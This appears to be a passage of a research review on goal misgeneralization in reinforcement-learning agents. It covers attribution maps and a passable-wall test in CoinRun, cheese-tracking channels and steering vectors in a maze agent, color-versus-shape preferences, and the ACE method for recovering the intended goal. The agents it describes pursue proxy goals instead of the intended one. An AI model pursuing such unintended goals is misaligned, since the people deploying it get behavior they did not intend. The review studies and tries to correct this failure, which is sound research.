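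The comparison measures an average, so it would not detect the coin's effect if the coin raised the value estimate in some frames and lowered it in others. The result also may not apply to the published agent, which had a different network. That agent's value estimate rose when its network misidentified a background shape as a coin, so its critic apparently reacted to coins, at least in some surroundings. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) later found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

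Koch and colleagues also made their own attribution maps, using a simpler method than the OpenAI researchers used. They calculated the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, averaged it over the color channels and blurred the result. They considered only the size of each attribution because the sign was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, both on ordinary levels and on levels where the coin had been moved. The coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out only occasionally.

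These maps ignore the sign, so they can't show whether an object raises or lowers the estimate. A plain gradient also misses effects that have leveled off, so a coin could matter to the estimate and still hardly show up. The wall may stand out partly because of how it looks. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that feature attributions depend heavily on structural properties of an image that are unrelated to what the network learned to use for prediction, and a long wall is a much more prominent structure than a small coin. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's output, can look plausible even when the network's weights have been replaced with random numbers.

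From the attribution maps alone, Koch and colleagues concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gave them much better evidence that the coin didn't matter.

### A wall the agent can walk through

The critic gave high values to states near the end wall, and the policy headed for the end of the level. The levels with a passable end wall show that the two were pursuing different proxy goals.

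In a typical run, the value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent that acted on its critic's estimates would stay there, or come back after going too far. Instead, the agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 percent if the cases were independent.

The team describes the critic's proxy goal as "move to the wall" and the policy's as "move right". They say the policy had learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

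The policy conflicts with the critic that helped train it because PPO uses the critic only to judge actions that the agent takes during training. On the training levels, moving right always brought the agent closer to both the wall and the coin, and the level ended when it took the coin. "Move right" and "move to the wall" led to the same actions on all of them. The agent was never on the far side of the end wall, so it could not learn from the critic's lower estimates there.

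Koch and colleagues add that this kind of disagreement could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. Someone could then inspect the critic, find no error in its value estimates, and still have an agent that runs past the coin.

### Coins and walls that always appear together

The OpenAI researchers had already used a toy case to explain why some attributions had unexpected signs, and it also helps explain why the coin's positive attribution didn't predict coin-seeking. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall.

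All of these networks give the same estimate on ordinary levels, where the coin and the wall appear together, so training on those levels can't make one more accurate than another. Moving the coin away from the wall makes their estimates differ.

The network might also combine the two objects in some way other than adding their effects. It could raise the estimate by 2 points only when it detects both, or by 2 points whenever it detects at least one. In both cases the network treats the coin and the wall alike, so integrated gradients divides the 2 points equally between them. The table compares, in percentage points, the coin's attribution on ordinary levels with the effect each object would have alone.

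| How the network raises its estimate | Attribution to the coin on ordinary levels | Effect of the coin alone | Effect of the wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin, 1 for the wall | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for the coin, −1 for the wall | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 for the coin, 2 for the wall | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 only if both are visible | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 if either is visible | +1 | +2 | +2 |

An agent that moves toward whatever raises its value estimate most would go to a moved coin and avoid the end wall if it used the 3 − 1 network. With the 0 + 2 network, it would ignore the coin and run to the wall. With the 1 + 1 network, it would have no preference between the coin and the wall.

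A positive attribution to the coin rules out only the network that ignores it. Three of the other networks give the coin the same attribution of +1 on ordinary levels, but a coin on its own raises their estimates by 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on the network. So even a perfectly accurate attribution map for ordinary levels isn't enough to predict what the critic will do when the coin moves.

The critic in the team's own agents looks most like the network that ignores the coin, because its estimates were high near the end whether or not a coin was visible. The published agent fits the network that needs both objects somewhat better. Its coin feature had positive attribution on ordinary levels, and the coin mostly lost that attribution when it moved. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. But that shape comes from only one frame, and Hilton's objections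 apply to the rest of the evidence, so the match is tentative.

The published agent could detect walls. Among the 16 patterns in the raw activations of layer 2b, the researchers labeled one "short left-facing wall" and another "long left-facing wall". But none of the four attribution features was a wall, so someone looking only at those four features would have seen the coin raise the estimate but not the wall that always accompanied it.

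Other attribution methods have similar trouble with correlated inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists among the known failures of SHAP, a popular method, that it can divide credit arbitrarily among correlated features. *Feature salience* argues more generally that many questions people ask of attribution depend on each feature's causal role in producing the data, which current methods can't identify. In CoinRun, we know that taking the coin produces the reward and that the wall is merely nearby, but nothing in ordinary levels trains the network to treat them differently.

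### Good news for the critic

Even if we knew exactly how the critic combined the coin and the wall, we still wouldn't know what the agent will do, because the critic doesn't choose the actions. The map explained the critic's value estimate. To predict that the agent would seek the coin, we also had to assume that the policy pursues whatever raises that estimate, and the passable wall shows that this assumption can be false.

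An object can also raise the critic's value estimate without being the policy's goal. On an ordinary level, a visible coin means that the agent has survived most of the level and will probably get the reward soon. An accurate critic should therefore raise its estimate when the coin appears, even if the policy only ever runs right.

The attributions in the team's post covered only the value function. The evidence about the policy came from watching the agent play. The two outputs are easy to confuse, and one commenter wrote in a draft newsletter summary of the post that both the policy and the value function attend much more to the wall than to the coin.

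The OpenAI researchers could instead have calculated attributions for the policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, since integrated gradients works for any output, including the probability of moving right. On ordinary levels, however, the coin and the end wall are both to the right, so the policy's attributions would have had the same problem with correlated objects.

Editing the weights would have been more direct, but the researchers reported no edit for the coin feature. If an agent blinded to coins completed ordinary levels as often as before, that would suggest it doesn't need to see the coin to find its way. A drop in success would be harder to interpret, because the coin feature also carries information about velocity, and without it the agent might misjudge its jumps.

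### Checking a map by changing the game

Researchers had warned about this use of attribution before anyone moved the coin. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps to explain the behavior of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They started from 90 papers and found 11 that made claims based on such maps, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

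They recommend stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. The experimenter then changes the state of the game and checks whether the saliency map changes as predicted. Most saliency methods instead alter pixels directly, for example by blurring part of the frame. This can produce images that the game never would, and the network's response to them may mean little.

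Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind on agents that played Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Agents are often said to learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the maps did highlight the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which undermines the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

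Their second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The experimenters changed the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For each change, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274, so similar saliency maps could accompany quite different behavior.

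The remaining claim, based on watching the saliency maps, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their saliency. The experimenters could have rejected the claim from the measurements alone, without changing the game.

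Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring possible explanations but can't establish them. They tested only two games, and their maps traced the network's output to regions of the image rather than to hidden features. Their results therefore don't measure how reliable the CoinRun attributions were. The OpenAI researchers also did more checking than most of the surveyed work did, though not for the coin feature.

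In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, a claim about that feature would be that the coin is salient, so the agent has learned to recognize coins and therefore moves toward them. The OpenAI researchers never claimed that recognizing coins makes the agent move toward them, but a reader of their maps could easily have assumed it. Moving the coin would test that assumption.

Moving the coin changes two things at once, since it creates frames with a coin but no end wall and frames with an end wall but no coin. A more complete test would compare all four combinations: both objects, only the coin, only the wall, and neither. The comparison of 950 images comes close because it varied both the stage of the level and whether a coin was visible.

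### Whether attribution could have prompted the test

The OpenAI researchers wrote about the link between coins and long walls in 2020, the year before the moved-coin results. That link naturally raises the question of what would happen if someone separated the two. The researchers also advised care in interpreting attributions. Among their open questions, they noted that relying on example images can fail to distinguish what causes a behavior from what merely accompanies it.

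So attribution could have prompted the experiment. The unexpected signs led the researchers to think about correlated objects, and moving one of those objects is a natural way to investigate. But they used the correlation only to explain odd-looking maps, not to predict the agent's goal. Koch and colleagues arrived at the experiment through a general argument about proxy goals. Anyone who had watched a few levels could also have noticed, without attribution, that the coin is always near the end wall.

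The CoinRun maps divided up the value estimate on ordinary levels. Whether the policy would follow the coin somewhere else is a causal question about a different output on different levels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes many failures of attribution as cases where someone uses a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for, such as a causal one. It would therefore be unfair to count the missed prediction as an error in the attributions.

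*200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, part of a series of open problems about reverse-engineering neural networks, asks whether anyone can build on the OpenAI techniques to predict the misgeneralization. Researchers already know how the original agent behaves, so predicting its behavior correctly would prove little. A better test would include some agents trained with the coin always at the end and others trained with moved coins. Without knowing which were which, the researchers would have to predict, using only ordinary levels, which agents would follow a moved coin.

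One way to make such a prediction would be to remove the coin from the end of an ordinary level and see whether the agent's action probabilities change. If the agent only runs right, they should stay about the same. If it seeks the coin, they may change, although it might still run right without seeing a coin because that is where coins usually are. Attribution could help identify other objects to remove, starting with the wall.

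## Finding and steering the goal features of a maze-solving agent

In Maze, researchers tried both remedies on agents from the same family. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the cheese's position over a larger part of the maze for each one. Other researchers then looked inside one of these agents, found features that track the cheese's location, and edited them to change where the mouse goes.

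### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version of Procgen's Maze in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a test based on an idea from Hubinger. The trained agent solves new mazes, but when the cheese is somewhere else, it ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built their own version of the corner maze to study training on adversarially chosen levels.

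Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region in that corner, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 squares. They tested every agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

The CoinRun agents trained by Shah and colleagues needed much less variation in training. They had seen the coin only in the last fifth of the level but collected it anywhere. Differences between the games may explain this, though nobody has tested it. A CoinRun agent can't see how far along the level it is, but the Maze frame always shows the whole maze, so the network can read the corner's position from the image. A mouse can also collect all its reward in training by heading for the corner and turning toward the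 cheese only when it gets close.

The share of a maze that the region covers also depends on the maze's size. A 5 by 5 region covers 4 percent of the largest mazes (25 by 25 squares) but all of the smallest (3 by 3). An agent trained with that region has therefore practised on some mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, yet it still favors the corner in larger ones.

### Retraining with a reward learned from GPT-4

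Langosco and colleagues trained a new agent for each region size. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) instead tried to change an agent's goal partway through training. They trained it for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward, then showed 300 of its runs to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent might fail to generalize. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location always occurred together, and it suggested varying the location.

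The researchers assumed that they couldn't train the agent directly on mazes with the cheese anywhere, for example because no reward was available there. They ran the agent on these mazes, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. They then trained the agent for another 25 million steps on the original mazes, using the learned reward instead of the original one. In 77 percent of cases, GPT-4 could correctly judge whether a run had reached the cheese, although it could solve only 10 percent of the mazes itself.

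For region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, the retrained agents earned more reward on mazes with the cheese anywhere than agents trained for the same time with the ordinary reward. They also still earned the maximum reward on the training mazes. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, so even a better reward model had nothing to penalize.

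This comes close to correcting an existing agent, but the evidence is limited. The researchers describe training one agent of each type for each region size, and agents that differ only in their random seed can generalize differently.

### When the mouse chooses the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the published agent trained with the 5 by 5 region. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory.

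The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one direct route from the mouse to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually begin together and split at a single point, the decision square. Mini and colleagues ran the agent on 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in its usual region. This left 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

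It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so "go to the corner" is not a full description of what this agent pursues. To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They used three distances:

- from the cheese to the top right square, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the path
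- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

As each of these increased, the mouse became less likely to reach the cheese. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

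Most of the improvement comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Leaving out that distance lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than 1 percentage point. This is consistent with an agent that learned to collect cheese, but only in the part of the maze where cheese used to be.

More surprisingly, the straight-line distance to the cheese also helped predict the mouse's behavior. The mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that cared only about getting its reward soon would count steps instead. The researchers therefore think that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. When they repeated the regression on agents trained with 13 different region sizes, the weight on this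 distance was zero for three of the agents and had the opposite sign for one.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues next looked for where the network represents the cheese. The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

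A channel that appears to track the cheese might also carry other information, so the researchers tested this by swapping activations. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels into its run on the original maze, and let the later layers finish the calculation. If the channels affect the mouse's behavior only by encoding the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

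Across 200 mazes, swaps from mazes where the cheese was in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for swaps from mazes where it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

A broader measure, the average change in action probabilities over all the squares in 30 mazes, gave a less clear result.

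| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping these channels disturbed the agent more than swapping random channels did. The researchers suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence actions in general. The averages are small partly because most squares in a maze offer only one sensible direction, whatever the goal.

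These results help answer Hilton's question about whether a CoinRun agent's early layers respond less to a moved coin or its later layers use that response less. In this maze agent, several channels still respond when the cheese is far from its usual region. The agent often detects the cheese and goes to the corner anyway, so the failure seems to come mostly from the later layers.

### Sending the mouse somewhere else

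If these channels determine where the mouse looks for cheese, changing them should redirect it. Mini and colleagues tested this on one of them, channel 55, by setting a single activation to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a chosen maze square. The mouse often went toward that square and ignored the real cheese. Unlike the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun, this edit changes an activation, so the network returns to normal as soon as the experimenter stops applying it.

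To measure how well the edit works, the researchers calculated a normalized path probability for each target. They took the probability of every action on the direct route to the target and computed the geometric mean:

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of steps. On a route of four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is about 0.36 and the normalized value about 0.78. Taking the root makes long and short routes comparable.

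In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all targets. Editing all 11 channels, with one activation in each set to +1.0, gave 0.695. The difference compounds over a route. If the target is ten steps away, 0.647 per step gives a 1.3 percent chance of reaching it without a wasted move, and 0.695 gives 2.6 percent. The mouse can still arrive after a detour, which this measure doesn't count.

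Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. That would make it like the CoinRun agent, which could still avoid many buzzsaws after losing its main buzzsaw feature. Alternatively, a single artificial spike may be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

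The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner. Swapping activations had the same limit. When the researchers copied activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead. So the edits can make the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else, but it ignores this artificial cheese in much the same places as it ignores real cheese.

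Retargeting therefore steers the agent but doesn't correct it, because the attraction to the corner remains.

### Vectors that work in only one direction

The researchers had another type of activation edit that seems better suited to correcting the agent, because it aims at the goals themselves. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

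cheese vector = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

Here A stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every step of the run:

edited activations = A(current frame) + α × cheese vector

With α = −1, the edit subtracts the vector. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. After the mouse moves, the activations change but the vector is still the one from the start, so an exact match is no longer guaranteed.

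Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse mostly went toward the top right instead.

Turner, who supervised the project, found a vector for the corner in a similar way. A colleague had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when a path led all the way to the corner. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this corner vector attracted the mouse to the corner, even in some mazes where the mouse had previously stopped short. A vector computed in one maze often worked in another, although vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to odd places in large ones.

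Correcting the agent would require the opposite changes, making the cheese more attractive or the corner less so. Neither worked.

| Edit | Effect on the mouse | Would the intended effect help to correct the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Seeks the cheese much less | No |
| Add the cheese vector | No change in seeking the cheese | Yes |
| Add the corner vector | Seeks the corner more | No |
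| Subtract the corner vector | No decrease in seeking the corner | Yes |

Mini and colleagues tried to optimize the strength, α, for both vectors, but it made no appreciable difference. Turner found that adding half the corner vector had a minor effect in one maze, while adding 20 times the vector made the agent's actions incoherent.

Combining the two working edits, by subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector, made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. This shows fairly flexible control, but the combination makes the original fault worse.

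Turner also tried the cheese vector on the agents trained with other region sizes. Subtracting it reduced cheese-seeking in nearly all the agents that ever left their route for cheese. The agent trained with the cheese always in the corner never left its route for cheese, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove.

### Possible reasons for the asymmetry

Nobody has explained the asymmetry. Turner wrote "I wish I knew why" about the failure of subtracting the corner vector. The experiments offer some clues about the cheese vector, though.

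The vector seems to affect whether the network detects cheese at a certain place, rather than how much the agent values cheese in general. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting it made the agent behave almost exactly as if the cheese were gone. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but usually not if it was farther away. If the vector represented a general interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is.

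If this is right, adding the vector strengthens a signal that is already clear. The effect could level off, as in the earlier toy value function, where a coin activation above 1 made no further difference. Doubling the signal would then have very little effect, even though removing it would have a large one. The vector doesn't change how the later layers weigh cheese against location, so the mouse would still go to the corner.

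This interpretation also gives some reason to doubt that the 11 channels represent the agent's goal. They may only record where the cheese is, and the swapping experiments fit either description. The difference matters for repairing the agent, because strengthening a record of the cheese's position won't help if the agent already has that information and doesn't act on it.

It is harder to explain why subtracting the corner vector fails, and the explanations here are conjecture. The vector captures what changes when a path to the extreme corner opens. Most mazes have no such path, so the signal may already be absent, leaving nothing to subtract. Part of the next block also sets negative activations to zero, so pushing a signal below zero may have little further effect there. Or the attraction to the corner may come from several places in the network, in which case removing one contribution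 would leave the others.

Adding the cheese vector may also have had little effect in half of the 100 mazes because the mouse already turned toward the cheese there with a probability above 0.81. But this can't explain why the vector didn't help in the mazes where the mouse usually chose the corner.

### Removing the signal to go up

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a later study of the same agent, came closer to a correction by examining the last convolutional layer, which is nearer the output. It describes channels in that layer that correspond to directions. One of them, channel 121, is highly active when the agent should go up.

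The study used 25 by 25 mazes in which the mouse was at a decision square and this channel was strongly active. When the cheese was in its usual region, it lay upward in 99.5 percent of the mazes, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95 percent of the time, but going up led to the cheese in only 35 percent of the mazes. In most of the others, it led toward the corner.

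Removing the signal to go up should therefore help on balance when the cheese is low in the maze. Researchers tested this by placing the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 smaller mazes and setting channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent without the edit. The edit turned 157 failures into successes and 35 successes into failures.

However, those mazes were chosen because the mouse rarely needs to go up in them. The edit would presumably make the mouse do worse in mazes where it has to go up to reach the cheese. Like retargeting, the edit depends on someone knowing roughly where the cheese is, so it doesn't give the agent the intended goal.

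Both tendencies may exist, in what the study describes as a wild guess, because the agent first learned to go to the corner and then began learning to seek the cheese, and training ended once it succeeded every time, before the old habit was gone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also analyzed a maze-solving network and found features for walls and pathways, and a bias toward the top right corner.

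### Computing a vector from actions

In the more recent *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) suggest another way to compute steering vectors. They trained an agent in a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal, then tried to make it prefer one route without changing its weights.

A common way to build a steering vector is to average the activations from runs that took the desired route and subtract the average from runs that took the other. This failed in the grid tested. The agent took the upper route 43 percent of the time unedited and 41 percent of the time with a vector meant to favor that route.

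The method fails because the agent has no memory. At the fork, it sees the same frame whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are the same in both cases and their difference is zero. Any difference between the averages comes from what the agent sees after it has chosen, so the resulting vector represents the upper route but doesn't make the agent take it.

Poupart and colleagues instead asked how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of each action. In the simplest case, where the agent itself produced the runs, their vector is

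v = average of (Gₜ − b) × ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability of the action taken in frame oₜ, and ∇ₕ log π is the change in activations that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Gₜ is a score for how well the run went from then on, and b is a typical score to compare it with. The formula resembles an ordinary training update, but it changes the activations instead of the weights.

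Suppose the agent can only go up or down at the fork, and going up scores +1 while going down scores −1. Anything that makes one action more likely makes the other less likely, so their gradients point in opposite directions. Multiplying the gradient for "down" by its score of −1 reverses it, so both runs contribute to the same vector.

This vector raised the share of runs that took the upper route from 43 to 82 percent. A vector for the lower route raised the share that took the lower route from 57 to 83 percent. Ordinary further training did slightly better, reaching 86 percent for the upper route and 92 percent for the lower.

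The cancellation at the fork doesn't explain the asymmetry in Maze, because the cheese and corner vectors compare different images rather than different choices in the same image. But both cases show that a vector that captures a difference between situations may not change the agent's choice in the desired direction. Scoring runs in Maze by whether the mouse reached the cheese would give a vector designed for the missing correction. Poupart and colleagues tested their method on the grid, chess puzzles and simulated football, so it is still unknown whether it could correct the corner-seeking mouse. Correcting the mouse this way would also require someone to score runs on mazes where the cheese has moved.

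### Color or shape

The obvious variable to change in the corner agent's training mazes is the position of the cheese. The right variable is harder to find for Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line agent, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. That figure is from 102 test runs, leaving out those where the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line, so its choices don't necessarily show that it learned "yellow" rather than "line".

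They removed this difference by redrawing the objects, and simplified the mazes so that training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. Most of the 100 agents they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility wasn't the whole reason. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training had differed only in the random seed.

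The likely reason is that images store separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can find a yellow line using the red values, the green values or both, and nothing in training favors one of these over the others. If it relies on green, a green line still looks like its goal and a red line hardly shows up. The agent's apparent preference for a shape may therefore be a preference for one of the color values.

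To check the color explanation, the researchers trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so someone examining only a handful of agents would probably miss it.

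In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite overall tendency in another maze task, where shape generally influenced agents' choices more than color did. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then let the agents choose between pairs of unfamiliar objects. The two studies used different objects, colors and image sizes, so it isn't safe to assume that agents prefer color, even in simple mazes.

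Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then on another. The agents stayed partly attracted to features of the first object, even if the second object didn't share them. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature. Repairing an agent through further training therefore calls for caution, since the old goal may persist and make the new one harder to learn.

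Brown and Young could still predict the agents' choices by giving each object a single score. For about 90 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how the value of each feature changes during training. Such predictions could help designers decide, before training an agent, what to vary.

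If the designers want the agent to collect lines of any color, they can vary the line's color in the training levels. If they want it to collect only yellow lines, they have to include other yellow objects and lines of other colors, and reward neither. A designer who sees a yellow line on the screen has no obvious reason to suspect that some agents are looking for red and others for green.

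## Correcting a CoinRun agent without reward on the new levels

Training an agent on levels with moved coins teaches it to collect them because the game still rewards it for doing so. This requires a reward signal that stays correct in unusual situations, and designers may not have one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose training method relies on such a signal, point out that reward functions can be wrong in rare cases. They suggest that future methods treat the true goal as undetermined on levels that distinguish it from other goals, and still make the agent behave safely.

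Two groups have tried to get a CoinRun agent to collect moved coins without rewarding it on the new levels. One used an algorithm that works out what the original reward could have been for, and the other let the agent ask an expert for help.

### Two candidate rewards

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, by Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues, describes the algorithm, which is called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Aligned AI, a company founded by Armstrong and Gorman, developed it. Their general approach is concept extrapolation, in which an agent takes a concept it learned in training and extends it safely to new surroundings.

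The agent first trains on ordinary levels, which provide examples of situations with and without reward. Each example contains a gray bar that encodes the action and two successive frames, because the character has momentum. The agent then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saves what it sees in the first 50 steps of each level. This produces at most about 2,500 frames, with no information about reward.

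ACE compares the new frames with the old examples and produces two candidate reward functions, one that rewards reaching the right-hand end and one that rewards getting the coin. Both fit the ordinary levels perfectly.

The agent can then train to maximize the average of the two candidate rewards, which the researchers call the prudent option. Alternatively, a person can look at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and pick the one that shows the intended goal. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained on the coin reward for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, which is 0.05% of the 200 million steps the standard agent had trained for.

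### How frames without reward can help

The researchers describe ACE as proprietary and say only that it finds the candidates using unlabeled data and diversification. Diversification methods train several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features. DivDis, a published method the paper cites, trains one network with several outputs and penalizes it when one output's answers on unlabeled data reveal much about another's.

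In CoinRun, both outputs would have to recognize the rewarded moments on ordinary levels, where the coin and the end wall appear together. On the new levels, some frames show a coin far from the wall. An output that has learned "coin" scores these frames high, and one that has learned "right-hand end" scores them low. The scores show that the two outputs differ, but not which one is correct.

The group's post *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* adds that unlabeled data also helps people interpret the candidates. Someone who saw only ordinary levels couldn't tell the coin candidate from the other, because the same images would score highly under both.

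*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) has since openly described a method called ACE, which learns a set of concepts instead of a single one. The paper distinguishes incomplete correlations, which some labeled examples break, from complete ones, which none do. By these definitions, the correlation between the coin and the end of the level is complete in ordinary CoinRun. Training with reward on a few levels with moved coins makes it incomplete, which is a much easier problem. Other researchers can now examine the general approach, but the 2023 paper doesn't give enough detail to repeat the CoinRun experiment.

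### How often the agents got the coin

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The baseline is a program that switches at random between three ways of moving right.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin (%) | Gain over the baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline program | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42 | 9.92 |
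| ACE, one choice by a person | 71.70 | 16.20 |

A program that ignores the coin still gets it on more than half of the levels, so the gain over this baseline is more informative than the raw rate. The agent that received one human choice gained more than four times as much over the baseline as the standard agent did.

Some of this gain may not come from seeking the coin. If the standard agent's small advantage comes only from dodging hazards, its 59.13 percent success rate is the better estimate of accidental success. The ACE agent's improvement is then 12.57 points, which means it eliminated about 31 percent of the standard agent's failures.

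With 50,000 levels, the random choice of levels can shift the rates by only a few tenths of a point. But Armstrong and colleagues report one result per agent, with no repeated training, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary from run to run. They also don't report how an agent performs after the same 100,000 extra steps with the game's true reward. That comparison would show whether the remaining failures come from a flawed candidate or from too little training.

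The averaging agent may have done worse because averaging the two rewards favors leaving the coin for later, and the agent may die or get stuck before it returns. Suppose the coin is 50 steps away, the end of the level is 100 steps away, and each is worth 0.5. Taking the coin ends the level, so with the usual discount of 0.999 per step, an agent that takes it at step 50 earns 0.5 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.48. An agent that runs past it to the end and comes back for it at step 150 earns about 0.45 + 0.43 = 0.88. The paper doesn't examine this explanation.

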